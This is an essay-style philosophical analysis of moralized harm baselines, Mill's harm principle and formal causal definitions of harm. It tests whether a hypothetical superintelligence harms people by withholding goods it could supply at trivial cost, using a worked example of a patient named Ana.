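# Moralized baselines for harm and entitlements to what a superintelligence could supply

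## Harm baselines and the argument from cheap provision

A moralized baseline is a standard for judging harm that rests partly on moral claims about how a person should fare or how others should treat her. Suppose a child goes hungry because neither his babysitter nor a neighbour gives him dinner. On a moralized baseline, only the babysitter has harmed him, because only she owed him a meal. Philosophers disagree about whether the concept of harm should include moral claims at all. The dispute matters in practice because a long liberal tradition allows the state to coerce people only to prevent harm to others.

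Moralized baselines have an odd consequence for very capable agents. If people have a claim to whatever another agent could easily give them, then an agent that could easily give them almost anything harms them whenever it holds something back. The limiting case is a benevolent superintelligence, an agent that aims at people's good and is far more capable than the best human minds in practically every field. No existing AI system has such powers. The superintelligence is a hypothetical case for testing what happens to the premises as the effort needed to help falls towards zero.

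### What harm is measured against

On most accounts, to harm someone is to make her worse off than she is in some comparison situation, called the baseline. Northcott's *Harm and Causation* analyses harm as a subject's being caused to be worse off, and makes the contrast part of the analysis. In everyday injuries, nobody needs to specify the baseline. Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* gives the example of Ann, who throws a stone and breaks Bob's nose. Bob is worse off than he was a minute earlier, than he would have been if Ann hadn't thrown the stone, and than he would have been if she had respected her duty not to injure him, so he is harmed whichever of these baselines we use.

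The candidate baselines give different verdicts on omissions. Suppose Ana's welfare is 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and she has an illness that will leave her at 40 if untreated. Partial treatment would bring her to 70 and a cure to 90. A superintelligence could easily cure her but does not, and she ends up at 40.

The temporal baseline is how well off a person was before the act or omission. Ana was at 60, so she has lost 20. The counterfactual baseline is how well off she would have been without the act or omission. She would be at 90 if the superintelligence had not withheld the cure, so her loss is 50. The duty-based baseline, the main moralized one, is how well off she would be if the agent had fulfilled its duties to her, so her loss cannot be calculated until those duties are settled. It is 0 if the superintelligence owes her nothing, 30 if it owes her partial treatment, and 50 if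 it owes her the cure.

| Baseline | Level for comparison | Loss if Ana gets nothing (40) | Loss if Ana gets partial treatment (70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 60 | 20 | None: she gains 10 |
| Counterfactual, where the alternative was the cure | 90 | 50 | 20 |
| Duty-based, nothing owed | 40 | 0 | None: she gains 30 |
| Duty-based, partial treatment owed | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Duty-based, cure owed | 90 | 50 | 20 |

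In the last column, a superintelligence that raises Ana from 60 to 70 has left her better off, but on two of the five rows it has still harmed her by 20.

Each baseline has problem cases. Holtug (2002) raised one for the temporal baseline in *The harm principle*, and Folland (2022) takes it up in *The Harm Principle and the Nature of Harm*. Someone's pain is about to go away, and I make it continue. I have plainly harmed him, yet he is in no more pain than before. Similarly, if Ana had been about to recover from 60 to 90 on her own and a bystander stopped the recovery, she would stay at 60 and the temporal loss would be zero. The temporal view still has defenders, such as Zhou (2024), whose *What it means for an event to harm* builds a historical baseline into the claim that an event harms a person by causing her to be worse off.

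The counterfactual baseline handles interrupted recovery well, and many philosophers treat it as the standard account. But its figure of 50 for Ana assumes that the superintelligence would have cured her if it had acted. If it would have given her partial treatment instead, the loss is 30. Petersen (2020), in *Harm and Criminalization*, shows the same dependence on the alternative with a donor who gives 5% of his salary to charity. The donor has harmed the recipients if he would otherwise have given 6%, and benefited them if he would otherwise have given 4%. From here on, we stipulate that the alternative for Ana is the cure.

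A more familiar complaint is that the counterfactual baseline counts every failure to benefit someone as a harm. In the stock example, Batman decides not to give Robin a set of golf clubs. Robin is worse off than he would have been with the clubs, so the baseline implies that Batman has harmed him, which almost nobody believes. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) defends the counterfactual account by separating principles about whether a harm exists from principles about who is responsible for it. One could then say that Ana has suffered a harm of 50 and leave open whether the superintelligence is responsible for it.

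The duty-based baseline handles the golf clubs more directly, since Batman owes Robin no clubs and Robin's loss is therefore zero. But it shares some of the counterfactual baseline's problems. Folland describes a robber who takes a homeless person's few belongings while an accomplice stands ready to take them if he does not. The victim would have lost her things anyway, so on the counterfactual baseline the robber has not harmed her. Asking what would have happened had the robber done his duty gives the same answer, because the accomplice would then have stepped in. Getting the right result requires asking how the victim would have fared if everyone had done their duty, which is a different and more demanding baseline.

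Some philosophers hold non-comparative accounts, on which being badly off is itself a harm, whatever the alternatives were. Unruh thinks that neither this view nor the temporal one classifies every harm correctly, and she combines them. Petersen's main objection to the non-comparative view is that death can be bad for a person although being dead is not a condition she experiences. On the non-comparative view, Ana at 40 may well be badly off, but someone at 90 whom a superintelligence could raise to 95 is not, so the view gives no reason to call withholding the improvement a harm.

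### Mill's harm principle and why the baseline matters to it

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may exercise power over a person against his will only to prevent harm to others, and that his own good is not a sufficient reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* (2006) gives the example that the state may stop a man from beating up his neighbour but not from smashing his own property, even if the sight of it offends someone. Later liberals have drawn the line in different places. Joel Feinberg, who wrote the best-known modern study of the subject, in four volumes, held only that preventing harm is always a good reason for a criminal prohibition, and he allowed serious offence as a further one. Edwards, in *Harm Principles*, points out that there are many harm principles and that many objections apply to only some of them.

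In *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi divide the harm principle into two claims. The first is that preventing harm to others gives a pro tanto reason for coercion, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh. The second is that nothing else gives such a reason. Neither claim implies that harm is sufficient to justify coercion. They accept the first claim but reject the second, because liberals also tax people to provide public goods and protect rights whose violation need not harm anyone.

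How much liberty the harm principle leaves people depends almost entirely on how harm is defined. Holtug worries that if any negative effect on a person counts as harm, the principle no longer protects liberty well. In one of his cases, a host doesn't invite someone on a cruise. On the counterfactual baseline, the host has harmed the person who stays at home, so the state has a permissible reason to interfere with the guest list. On the temporal baseline, the host has done no harm, but neither has someone who prolongs another person's pain. Holtug also considers but rejects measuring harm against a normal human level of well-being. If that level were 50, a thief who pushed someone from 90 down to 60 would not have harmed them.

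Folland replies that the cruise is not really a counterexample, because harm is necessary but not sufficient for justified intervention. A defender of the principle can therefore grant that the host did harm and still condemn interference on other grounds, such as the waste of public resources. This reply keeps the principle consistent, but the host's protection now depends on a judgement about resources rather than on harm, and that judgement can favour interference when coercion requires few of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related complaint by John Gray that once conduct crosses the threshold of harm, even a trivial harm could support a substantial restraint.

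McLeod and colleagues call this difficulty a "scope problem" and try to solve it without appealing to duties. They define harm, roughly, as damage to a living thing's body, or conditions in its surroundings, that impair its capacity to meet its needs. For human beings, they also count impairment of the capacities that citizens use to judge what is just and to form a view of the good life. Ana's illness is a harm on this account, but missing a cruise is not.

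A duty-based baseline also shrinks the category, excluding the host because he owed no invitation. It fits Mill's own remarks better than one might expect. Mill held that a person may cause evil to others by inaction, and that society may compel some positive acts, such as giving evidence in court and saving a life, when they are obviously a person's duty. He added that compulsion in such cases calls for much more caution, and he treated holding people answerable for failing to prevent evil as an exception to the rule of holding them answerable for doing it.

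### The argument in steps

With the baselines and the principle in place, the argument from cheap provision runs as follows.

1. An agent harms a person if it leaves her worse off than it owes her to be.
2. An agent owes people whatever it can supply to them at trivial cost.
3. A superintelligence could supply almost every good at trivial cost.
4. So a superintelligence that withholds almost any good harms the person who goes without it.
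5. Harm licenses intervention.
6. So withholding almost any good licenses intervention.

"Withholding" covers refusing a good, attaching conditions to it and blocking someone else who would supply it. "Trivial cost" includes what the supplier could otherwise have done with the resources, so a cure that used up the medicine for a thousand other patients would not qualify. The inference from (1), (2) and (3) to (4) also assumes that the good would in fact make the person better off and that she has not released the superintelligence from its duty. The superintelligence's motive is irrelevant to the argument, because Ana is left at 40 whether it withholds her cure out of spite or for what it takes to be her own good.

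The argument depends mostly on step (2), which also changes what the duty-based baseline counts as harm. That baseline was attractive because it kept harm narrow. Batman could keep his golf clubs and the host could choose his guests without harming anyone, because neither owed anything. But if agents owe whatever they can cheaply supply, the duty-based figure for Ana rises to 50, the same as the counterfactual figure. Missed kindnesses count as harms again, and because each is now also a breach of duty, they can no longer be dismissed as harms that wrong nobody. Someone who accepts step (2) could consistently put Ana's loss at 0 while the cure would cost its supplier a fortune and at 50 once it becomes nearly free, even if nothing about her or her illness has changed.

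How alarming the conclusion is depends on what "licenses" means in step (5). If it means that harm gives a pro tanto reason for intervention, which is all that McLeod and colleagues defend, then (6) means only that there is always some reason to make a superintelligence hand over what it withholds, and there may be much stronger reasons not to. If it means that harm is enough to justify intervention, (6) is startling, but (5) is then much stronger than anything in Mill. Step (5) also leaves open who may be coerced. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* discusses whether Mill allowed interference only with harmful conduct, or also with harmless conduct when interfering would prevent harm. On the wider reading, a hospital that has withheld nothing could be made to help treat Ana.

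No known source states all six steps of the argument together, and the steps come from separate literatures. Step (1) uses the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of harm. Tahzib's *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle* quotes Raz as holding that one can harm a person "by denying him what is due to him". Step (2) generalizes from the duty to rescue a stranger when doing so requires almost no sacrifice. Step (5) is a version of Mill's position.

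Work on AI raises related questions at several points but does not make this argument. *The Future Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Humans and Human Rights* (2019) discusses what machines would owe humans and what humans would owe superintelligent machines. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) defines an interaction with an AI system as benefiting someone when it improves her freedoms, her real freedoms or the best life plans open to her. This definition uses a temporal baseline, since it compares her options before and after the interaction. A system that never interacts with Ana therefore neither benefits nor fails her.

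The forum post *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* estimates that a superintelligence enclosing the Sun to capture its energy would give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its income by leaving a gap wide enough for Earth's sunlight. The post compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion, and notes that he would say no. The comparison is used to predict what a superintelligence would do. Neither Arnault's refusal nor a superintelligence's would settle whether the superintelligence owed Earth the sunlight.

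## Harm as receiving less than one is owed

Step (1) of the argument from cheap provision relies on the duty-based baseline. The philosopher Monique Jonas (2016) adapts a formula for this baseline from Stephen Wilkinson's 2003 book on the trade in human bodies. Wilkinson's version depends on how a person ought to fare, and Jonas adds a clause that ties the "ought" to one agent's duties. On her version, A harms B if A leaves B worse off than B would have been if A had fulfilled his duties towards B.

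Let W be B's actual welfare and D the welfare she would have had if A had done his duty. The harm is D − W if that is positive, and zero otherwise. D serves as the "default utility" of formal models, the level of welfare below which an outcome can count as harm. For example, if a hospital owes Ana partial treatment, D is 70.

D is a level of welfare, but most duties concern conduct, which complicates the formula. The hospital owes Ana competent treatment, not a score of 70. If competent treatment would have failed, D is only 40, and a hospital that negligently sends her home has wronged her without harming her. D can also be indeterminate. Suppose the hospital is permitted to give either of two treatments, one that would bring Ana to 70 and one that would bring her to 80. The sensible value for D is probably 70, since the hospital would fulfill its duty by giving the weaker treatment.

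Jonas has a good example of a harm that the formula captures and the temporal baseline misses. An unscrupulous financial adviser recommends a pension scheme that grows much more slowly than others on the market but leaves the client's capital intact. To put figures on it, suppose she invests £100,000 and retires with £150,000. Competent advice would have given her £220,000, and the best scheme available would have given her £265,000. On the temporal baseline she has gained £50,000, so she has not been harmed. On the duty-based baseline she has lost £70,000. If the adviser was about to recommend the best scheme when somebody offered him a commission on the poor one, the counterfactual loss is £115,000. The duty-based figure seems the right one to hold against him, because he owed her competent advice and never promised her the best scheme.

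But the adviser has a duty to her because he took her on as a client. A stranger on a train who overhears her plans and knows of the better scheme could mention it as easily as the adviser could. Few people would conclude that he did her £70,000 of harm by keeping quiet. Anyone who accepts step (2), that agents owe people whatever they can supply with trivial effort or expense, seems committed to saying that he did. So the pension case supports step (1) but not step (2).

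### Children and the acceptable level

Jonas focuses mainly on children, whose circumstances raise problems for all the usual baselines. One of her cases is Amy, who is three and has had severe asthma since infancy. Her mother smoked throughout the pregnancy, and both parents have smoked around her since she was born. Amy was never well, so she has not declined from a better condition and, by the temporal baseline, has not been harmed.

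The counterfactual baseline handles Amy's case but does worse with food. Jonas points out that a sugary diet looks harmless compared with near-starvation, or with a diet full of heavy metals and saturated fat, but looks bad compared with brown rice, fresh fruit and good protein. A defender of the baseline can reply that the right comparison is with whatever the child would otherwise have eaten. That is correct, but it excuses the worst parents, since on this view a couple who would otherwise have half-starved their daughter do her no harm by raising her on sweets.

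The duty-based baseline compares her diet with the one her parents owe her. This is an improvement if we know what they owe. They owe her enough to eat and probably don't owe her the best diet money can buy, but most real disputes about parents fall in the wide range between those two. Calling a diet harmful won't settle these disputes for people who disagree about what the parents owe.

Another difficulty is that parents may have duties concerning a child that they don't owe *to* the child. Jonas notes that some parental duties may derive from the public good. Suppose, implausibly, that parents owed the duty to educate their children entirely to their fellow citizens. The formula would then imply that a boy whose parents keep him out of school, and who cannot read at twelve, has not been harmed, because the duty they breached wasn't owed to him. Most of us would sooner give up the formula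 than accept that conclusion.

Jonas keeps Wilkinson's "ought" but explains it without mentioning duties. On her interest-based baseline, A harms B if A leaves B worse off than B ought to be, meaning below an acceptable level of interest-fulfilment. The boy is therefore harmed no matter who was owed his schooling. Amy is harmed too, because constant trouble breathing leaves her well below the acceptable level for a three-year-old. The sugary diet is harmful if it leaves the child's health below the acceptable level, whatever else her parents might have fed her.

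Whether an act counts as harm now depends on where that level is. Suppose it is 65 for Ana. Leaving her at 40 harms her by 25. Giving her partial treatment, which brings her to 70, does her no harm, even if the hospital had promised her a cure. Injuring a healthy Ana so that she falls from 90 to 70 would not harm her either. Holtug found the same problem with using a normal human level of well-being. Jonas can avoid it by letting the acceptable level vary with the person and her situation, but the more it varies, the less guidance it gives.

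Saunders (2020) agrees that there has to be some threshold of adequate decision-making below which outsiders may override parents' decisions, but argues that this threshold need not be based on harm. If he is right, such a threshold could be a good test for intervention without being an account of harm.

Jonas recommends keeping her baseline alongside the others and using different ones in different contexts. That is reasonable advice for a family court, but it creates a problem for the argument from cheap provision, whose first step is supposed to hold for any agent and any good. If the right baseline varies with the context, the argument needs a reason to apply the duty-based one to a superintelligence. The interest-based baseline would give a much milder result, because an acceptable level does not obviously rise just because someone can supply more, although what people regard as acceptable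 health has certainly risen with medicine.

### Duties that nobody in particular can claim

Charity is another hard case. Suppose a rich woman has a duty to give away a tenth of her income but may choose who gets it. The money would lift 100 of 1,000 equally poor people out of poverty. If she gives nothing, she fails in her duty, but she didn't owe the money to any particular one of the thousand, so on the duty-based baseline she has harmed nobody.

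One could drop the words "towards B" from the formula and compare how each person fares with how he would have fared if she had given. The harm then falls on the 100 people she would have chosen, but if she never chose, there may be no fact about who they are. One could also treat each of the thousand as having lost a one-in-ten chance of help. This treats them equally, but it makes the harm a lost chance, which is not what the formula was meant to measure.

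If a superintelligence has only a general duty to do good, it can withhold Ana's cure without harming her, just as the rich woman can pass over any one of the thousand without harming that person. So step (2) has to give each person an entitlement, meaning a claim-right that she in particular holds.

### Raz's argument from duties to harms

The best-known defence of a duty-based baseline is in Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz was a perfectionist, someone who thinks that the state may encourage good ways of living, for example by funding the arts or taxing gambling. Critics of perfectionism object that such policies interfere with people who have harmed no one. Raz's response is to accept the harm principle and argue that people have misunderstood harm. Drawing on the passages that Tahzib quotes, we can set out the argument like this:

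1. One can harm a person by failing in a duty to her, even if it was a duty to improve her situation and the failure leaves her no worse off than before.
2. Governments have a duty to provide people with an adequate range of valuable options and the opportunity to choose among them.
3. So a government that fails to provide these things harms the people who should have had them.
4. So when a government carries out this duty, its action is consistent with the harm principle.

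Raz supports the opening premise, calling it a "common misconception" that harming someone must leave her worse off than she was. He also holds that calling something a harm already means calling it prima facie wrong, so the word has no definite content until a moral theory supplies some. Tahzib thinks this makes the harm principle nearly redundant as an explanation of what we owe one another.

The premise about governments rests on Raz's ideal of personal autonomy, on which a person is partly the author of her own life. According to *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty* (Burra 2016), she needs certain mental abilities (such as being able to plan), independence from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of options. Raz's account is most detailed on the last of these. The options must include choices with long-term consequences, such as friends and careers, as well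 as trivial ones. They must be varied enough for her to exercise, over her life, the capacities that human beings have an innate drive to use. They must also not be dominated by the need to hold on to the life she has.

Raz illustrates the limits with two imaginary people who are not autonomous. The Man in the Pit has only trivial choices, and the Hounded Woman can think of nothing except staying alive. A pianist threatened with broken fingers also lacks adequate options, even if he could have a satisfactory life doing something else. But Raz thinks autonomy is valuable only in the pursuit of the good, so a person who has no opportunity to do evil loses nothing that matters for autonomy.

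Step 3 follows if governments owe this duty to each person who would benefit, but Raz's theory makes this less clear than his argument suggests. Some of the options he has in mind depend on social institutions. For example, Burra points out that someone can regularly design buildings without being an architect, because being an architect requires a certain kind of social recognition. Burra also notes that Raz does not believe in a right to personal autonomy. If a government lets the institutions behind a profession decay, it may have failed in its duty without having owed that profession to anyone in particular. Raz answers that the failure harms "those it is meant to benefit", but people can be the intended beneficiaries of a duty without having a claim to its performance, as with the thousand poor people.

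In step 4, Raz is trying to show only that the harm principle doesn't forbid a government from doing its duty, not that anyone who fails to improve another person's life may be coerced.

The argument from cheap provision keeps Raz's account of harm but replaces his account of what people are owed. It assigns the duty to any agent that can help cheaply, rather than to governments, and it removes the limit on what is owed. For Raz, a government owes people an *adequate* range of options and no more. At 40, Ana may be so occupied with surviving that she resembles the Hounded Woman, in which case she has a strong claim to treatment under Raz's theory. At 70, she can probably make a career, keep up friendships and plan ahead. Raz's account of adequacy doesn't imply that she is owed the other 20 as well, however little the cure would cost, and his concern that people make their own lives might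 even count against supplying some goods. One can therefore accept Raz's whole account of harm and still deny that a superintelligence harms people by withholding most of what it could give them.

### Baselines, wrongs and rights violations

People often call harm a "moralized" notion without saying which of several views they mean. With a moralized baseline, morality is part of how a loss is measured. On other views, morality comes in only after the loss is measured, or harm doesn't require a loss at all.

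Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984) separates three senses of "harm". In a derivative sense, one can harm a thing, as when vandals harm a window. In a second sense, a person is harmed when something sets back her interests. In the third, to harm a person is to wrong her, usually by violating her rights. Feinberg's harm principle covers only setbacks to interests that are also wrongs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a professional tennis player who loses a competition and a shopkeeper driven out of business by a rival's better product. Both have suffered real setbacks, but nobody has wronged them, so under this principle the state has no reason to step in.

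Feinberg's requirement still needs a baseline, because we have to know what level an interest has been set back from. The table below gives Ana's results with the setback measured from where she started (60) and from where the superintelligence would otherwise have brought her (90). The last column gives her results on the view that harm simply is the violation of a right.

| What Ana is owed and what happens | Duty-based baseline | Wrongful setback, from 60 | Wrongful setback, from 90 | Harm as rights violation |
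|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owed nothing; gets nothing (40) | No harm | No harm: no wrong | No harm: no wrong | No harm |
| Owed partial treatment; gets nothing (40) | Harm of 30 | Harm of 20 | Harm of 50 | Harm |
| Owed the cure; gets partial treatment (70) | Harm of 20 | No harm: no setback | Harm of 20 | Harm |
| Owed the cure; gets nothing but recovers unaided (90) | No harm | No harm: no setback | No harm: no setback | Harm |

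The views agree only in the top row. When Ana is owed partial treatment and gets nothing, all of them imply that she is harmed, but they differ on how much. The figure of 50 includes 20 units of welfare she had no claim to. A follower of Feinberg might reasonably reply that only the wrongful part of a setback should count, which lowers the figure to 30, but that reply adopts a duty-based baseline.

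In the bottom row, the superintelligence broke its duty to Ana and she got better anyway. If harm is just the violation of a right, she has been harmed, just as she would have been if she had stayed ill. That seems a poor description of someone in perfect health, though she does have grounds for complaint. Raz's wording leaves it unclear whether he would say she was harmed. In one sentence he describes harm as leaving someone worse off than she should then be, which doesn't fit Ana, and in the next he describes it as failing in a duty to someone, which does.

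Interpreters of Mill also leave open whether violating a right is enough for harm. According to *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, Tunick (2024) takes harm in Mill to involve the violation of some right and not simply bad consequences. "Involve" could mean that the violation is enough, or that there must also be a loss, as Feinberg holds.

The argument from cheap provision doesn't need a moralized baseline, though it covers fewer cases on some of these views than on others. If we use Feinberg's requirement and measure setbacks from what would otherwise have happened, then withholding a cure that Ana would otherwise have received sets her back by 50, and step (2) provides the wrong that Feinberg also requires. If we measure setbacks from where a person started, the argument covers much less. It still applies to Ana as she falls from 60 to 40, but not to someone at 90 who could have been at 95,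 because nothing she had has been taken away or allowed to decline. Most of the goods that a superintelligence might withhold would be improvements of this second kind.

### Holtug's survey

Holtug (2002), in *El Principio de Daño*, the Spanish translation of his article on the harm principle, asks whether the principle can be rescued by moralizing harm, so that only wrongs count as harms. He sees why this appeals to liberals. People who consent to a risk would not be harmed when it goes badly, and a book would not harm the readers it offends, because no one has been wronged in either case. But this approach needs an account of what makes an act a wrong. The usual liberal answer is that it violates a right, and Holtug works through different theories of which rights people have.

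A utilitarian can say that people have whatever rights would appear in the best decision procedure, the set of rules that would do most for welfare if adopted. These would presumably include rights not to be killed, injured, deceived or robbed, and perhaps a right to health care, but no right not to be offended. Holtug objects that we can't use the resulting harm principle to determine what is right by utilitarian standards, because it forbids coercing someone for his own good even in the cases where doing so would produce more welfare. It could still be a useful rule, but a rule that allowed some exceptions might well be more useful. On the utilitarian theory, whether Ana has a right to cheap treatment depends on what would happen if people generally accepted such a right, including whether they would stop looking after themselves.

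A libertarian recognizes only negative rights, such as the right not to be killed or injured. A person who violates them sets aside someone else's plans and uses her merely as a means. On this view, the superintelligence could not harm Ana by withholding a cure, however cheap, unless it had also done something to her. Holtug thinks most liberals will find this view unacceptable because it could justify only a minimal state. He adds that anyone who cares about autonomy should also care whether people have what they need to live by their own plans, which some can't provide for themselves.

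This leads Holtug to Raz, who, he reports, holds that a person is harmed if she is made worse off than she was, or worse off than she is entitled to be. The entitlement condition covers the man whose pain somebody prolongs, since he presumably had a claim not to go on suffering. But Holtug argues that we can't tell what people are entitled to without a more or less complete theory of justice. For example, whether the poor have a legitimate claim to health care depends on how losing the money would affect the rich, and on what claims the rich have.

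When the cure costs almost nothing to supply, hardly anyone else has a claim that competes with Ana's, so we don't need a complete theory of justice to rule out competing claims. But the lack of competing claims doesn't show that Ana is owed the cure. A railway doesn't owe an empty seat to someone who hasn't bought a ticket, even if no one else has a claim to it.

Holtug's other objection to Raz concerns a bored housewife who amuses herself by firing stones from a sling at the legs of passers-by. The pain is sharp but brief. Raz counts pain as harm only when it affects a person's options or projects, and the passers-by will carry on with their day and careers as before. So Raz's version of the harm principle would not let the state stop her, which is absurd.

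Holtug concludes that no moralized concept of harm yields a plausible harm principle, except perhaps for a limited role in a decision procedure. But he allows that a conception of harm can be plausible even if the principle built on it fails to protect liberty. His survey therefore counts more against step (5), that harm licenses intervention, than against step (1).

The stone-thrower case doesn't refute step (1) either. Passers-by are surely owed not to be hit by stones, so on Jonas's formula the thrower harms them for as long as it hurts. The case does count against Raz's idea that only options and projects matter. But Raz can't simply drop that idea and count all welfare, because an adequate range of options set the limit on how much people are owed. If every pain and pleasure counts, he needs another way to explain why Ana, doing reasonably well at 70, has no claim to the rest.

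## Formal definitions of harm with a default level of welfare

In 2022 two groups of researchers published rival mathematical definitions of harm, intended for machines that have to weigh harms without a person's informal grasp of the concept. Both definitions can be applied only once someone supplies a standard of comparison. If that standard is what a person is owed, each definition becomes a version of the duty-based baseline, although neither group set out to defend a moralized baseline.

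### Default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, start from a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. One variable stands for the outcome. A utility function u gives each outcome a number from 0 to 1, and the modeller also picks a default utility d. Roughly, an act harms a person if she ends up below the default and the act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. If the agent did x and the outcome was o, the conditions are:

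- **H1.** u(o) < d.
- **H2.** For some alternative act x′ and some outcome o′, doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′, and u(o) < u(o′).
- **H3.** u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that x′ would really have led to.

An act that meets H1 and H2 harms the person. If it also meets H3 for the same alternative, it strictly harms her.

The outcomes o′ and o″ can differ because of how the definition treats causation. The usual test for whether x made a difference is to imagine x′ instead and let everything else change accordingly. Beckers and colleagues also allow us to hold some facts fixed as they actually were. In one of their examples, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so he is no worse off for having had it. But if we hold fixed that the cannonball didn't kill him,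 he would have survived if he hadn't had the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him. By the same reasoning, Folland's robber harmed his victim, even though an accomplice was ready to take her things if he did not. If we hold fixed that the accomplice took nothing, she would have kept her belongings if the robber had left her alone.

H3 matters when the alternative would have been worse. Suppose an autonomous car is about to hit a stationary car and swerves into a fence, which injures its passenger Bob (utility 0.5). The collision would have injured him much more severely (0). If we hold fixed that the two cars never collided, the swerve caused Bob to be injured rather than unhurt (1). With a default of 1, the car harmed him, but not strictly, because he would have ended up at 0 if it had not intervened. The manufacturer can then admit the harm and argue that it was justified. Bob disagrees,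 because he thinks the car could have alerted him and he would have steered clear of both the stationary car and the fence. If that option belongs in the model and Bob is right about his driving, the harm is strict. The verdict therefore depends on which acts the modeller treats as available, as well as on d.

### Golf clubs and tips

The default matters most when someone fails to give. When Batman keeps his golf clubs instead of giving them to Robin, H2 holds, because keeping them caused Robin to have no clubs rather than some. But Beckers and colleagues set d at Robin's utility without clubs, because nothing in the story entitles him to expect any, so H1 fails and there is no harm. If Robin had instead been Batman's caddy for many years and received a set at the start of every season, they think d could plausibly be his utility *with* clubs, in which case Batman harms him.

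In their other case, Batman decides to keep some money that he would otherwise have left as a tip. The causal equations are the same as for the golf clubs, and the utilities can be the same too. In the United States, where a waiter's income depends substantially on tips, they set the default at getting a tip, so Batman has harmed the waiter. They set it at getting no tip in European countries where nobody expects one, so there he has not harmed the waiter.

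The cases of the American diner and the man who keeps his golf clubs differ only in d, not in causes or welfare. But the reasons for choosing d aren't always moral. Someone who thinks tipping is a bad custom might agree that the waiter was expecting 20% but deny that anyone owed it to him. So a default utility is a moralized baseline only if moral claims help to determine it.

### Ana's treatment with three defaults

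On the 0-to-1 scale, Ana ends up at 0.4 with no treatment, 0.7 with partial treatment and 0.9 with the cure. Suppose the superintelligence can provide either treatment.

If d is 0.4, withholding both treatments doesn't harm Ana, because her welfare of 0.4 is not below the default and H1 fails. If d is 0.7, withholding both harms her, but partial treatment doesn't, because it brings her up to the default. If d is 0.9, the superintelligence strictly harms her even if it gives her partial treatment, which raises her from 0.4 to 0.7. She is still below the default (H1), and giving partial treatment rather than the cure caused her to be at 0.7 rather than 0.9 (H2). H3 also holds, since the cure would really have brought her to 0.9.

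H3 does not prevent this, even though partial treatment is better for Ana than no treatment. H3 concerns only the alternative used in H2, which here is the cure.

The same authors measure the amount of harm in a companion paper, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), *Quantifying Harm*. Relative to a given alternative, the harm is

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)),

and the harm an act does is the largest such figure across the alternatives. The "min" is there because the default may be out of reach. In their example, Alice has a $100 restaurant bill and only $5 in cash, where the customary tip would be $20. Taking each dollar of the tip to be worth 0.01 to the waiter, the default is 0.2. If she leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she leaves all $5, the harm is zero, because she had no more to give.

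Applied to Ana, the formula gives these amounts:

| Default | Cure available: gets nothing | Cure available: gets partial treatment | Only partial treatment available: gets nothing | Only partial treatment available: gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the invention of a cure turns partial treatment from harmless into a harm of 0.2, even though d is unchanged. A growing capacity to help can therefore increase harm without increasing what people are owed, provided the default was previously out of reach. Beckers and colleagues mention being alive and healthy as the default for everyone. If good health is set at 0.9, this default supports a limited version of the argument from cheap provision. A superintelligence would harm sick people by withholding cures, but it would not harm someone at 0.9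 by declining to raise her to 0.95.

Under step (2) of that argument, agents owe whatever they can easily supply. This goes much further because d itself then rises with an agent's capacity. Suppose d is always the best outcome that the superintelligence could easily bring about for Ana. Then whenever it could easily have done better for her than it did, u(o) < u(o′) ≤ d, so H1 holds. Batman did not count as harming Robin because H1 failed in his case. Here H1 holds whenever an agent could easily have given more, so giving only part of that help always counts as harming.

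Setting the default by what a superintelligence can easily achieve also rules out benefits. Beckers and colleagues allow the default to be an interval, with harm below its lower end and benefit above its upper end. For instance, if a suitable present for a child's birthday costs between $15 and $20, a guest harms the child by bringing a worse one and benefits her only by bringing a more expensive one. If the lower end for Ana is the best outcome that the superintelligence can easily achieve, the upper end must be at least as high, so nothing it easily does for her can count as a benefit. Even curing her completely would only avoid harming her. This is hard to believe, and it is a reason not to let the default d rise with what the superintelligence can do.

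One could avoid this result by leaving the cure out of the model. Beckers and colleagues discuss a similar case from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, in which Veronica pulls Betty out of a river and breaks her arm. Whether Veronica harmed Betty depends partly on whether the model includes a way of rescuing her without breaking the arm, and they think reasonable people could disagree about whether it should. There is less room for disagreement about a superintelligence, because it can provide the cure by stipulation, and a model that omits the cure is wrong about what it can do.

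### Default actions

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default *action*, written ā, where Beckers and colleagues use a default level of utility. If an agent does a in circumstances x and the outcome is y, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = ∫ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)} dy*.

Here y* is an outcome that the default action might have led to, and P is its probability given everything that actually happened. The harm is the average, weighted by P, of how much better off the person would have been in each outcome, counting an outcome as zero if she would have been worse off. If there is no uncertainty, the harm is the utility of the default action minus the actual utility, or zero if that is negative.

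Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, but doctors systematically prefer treatment 1. With "no treatment" as the default action, treatment 1 has an expected harm of zero, because everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the people it kills would have recovered without it.

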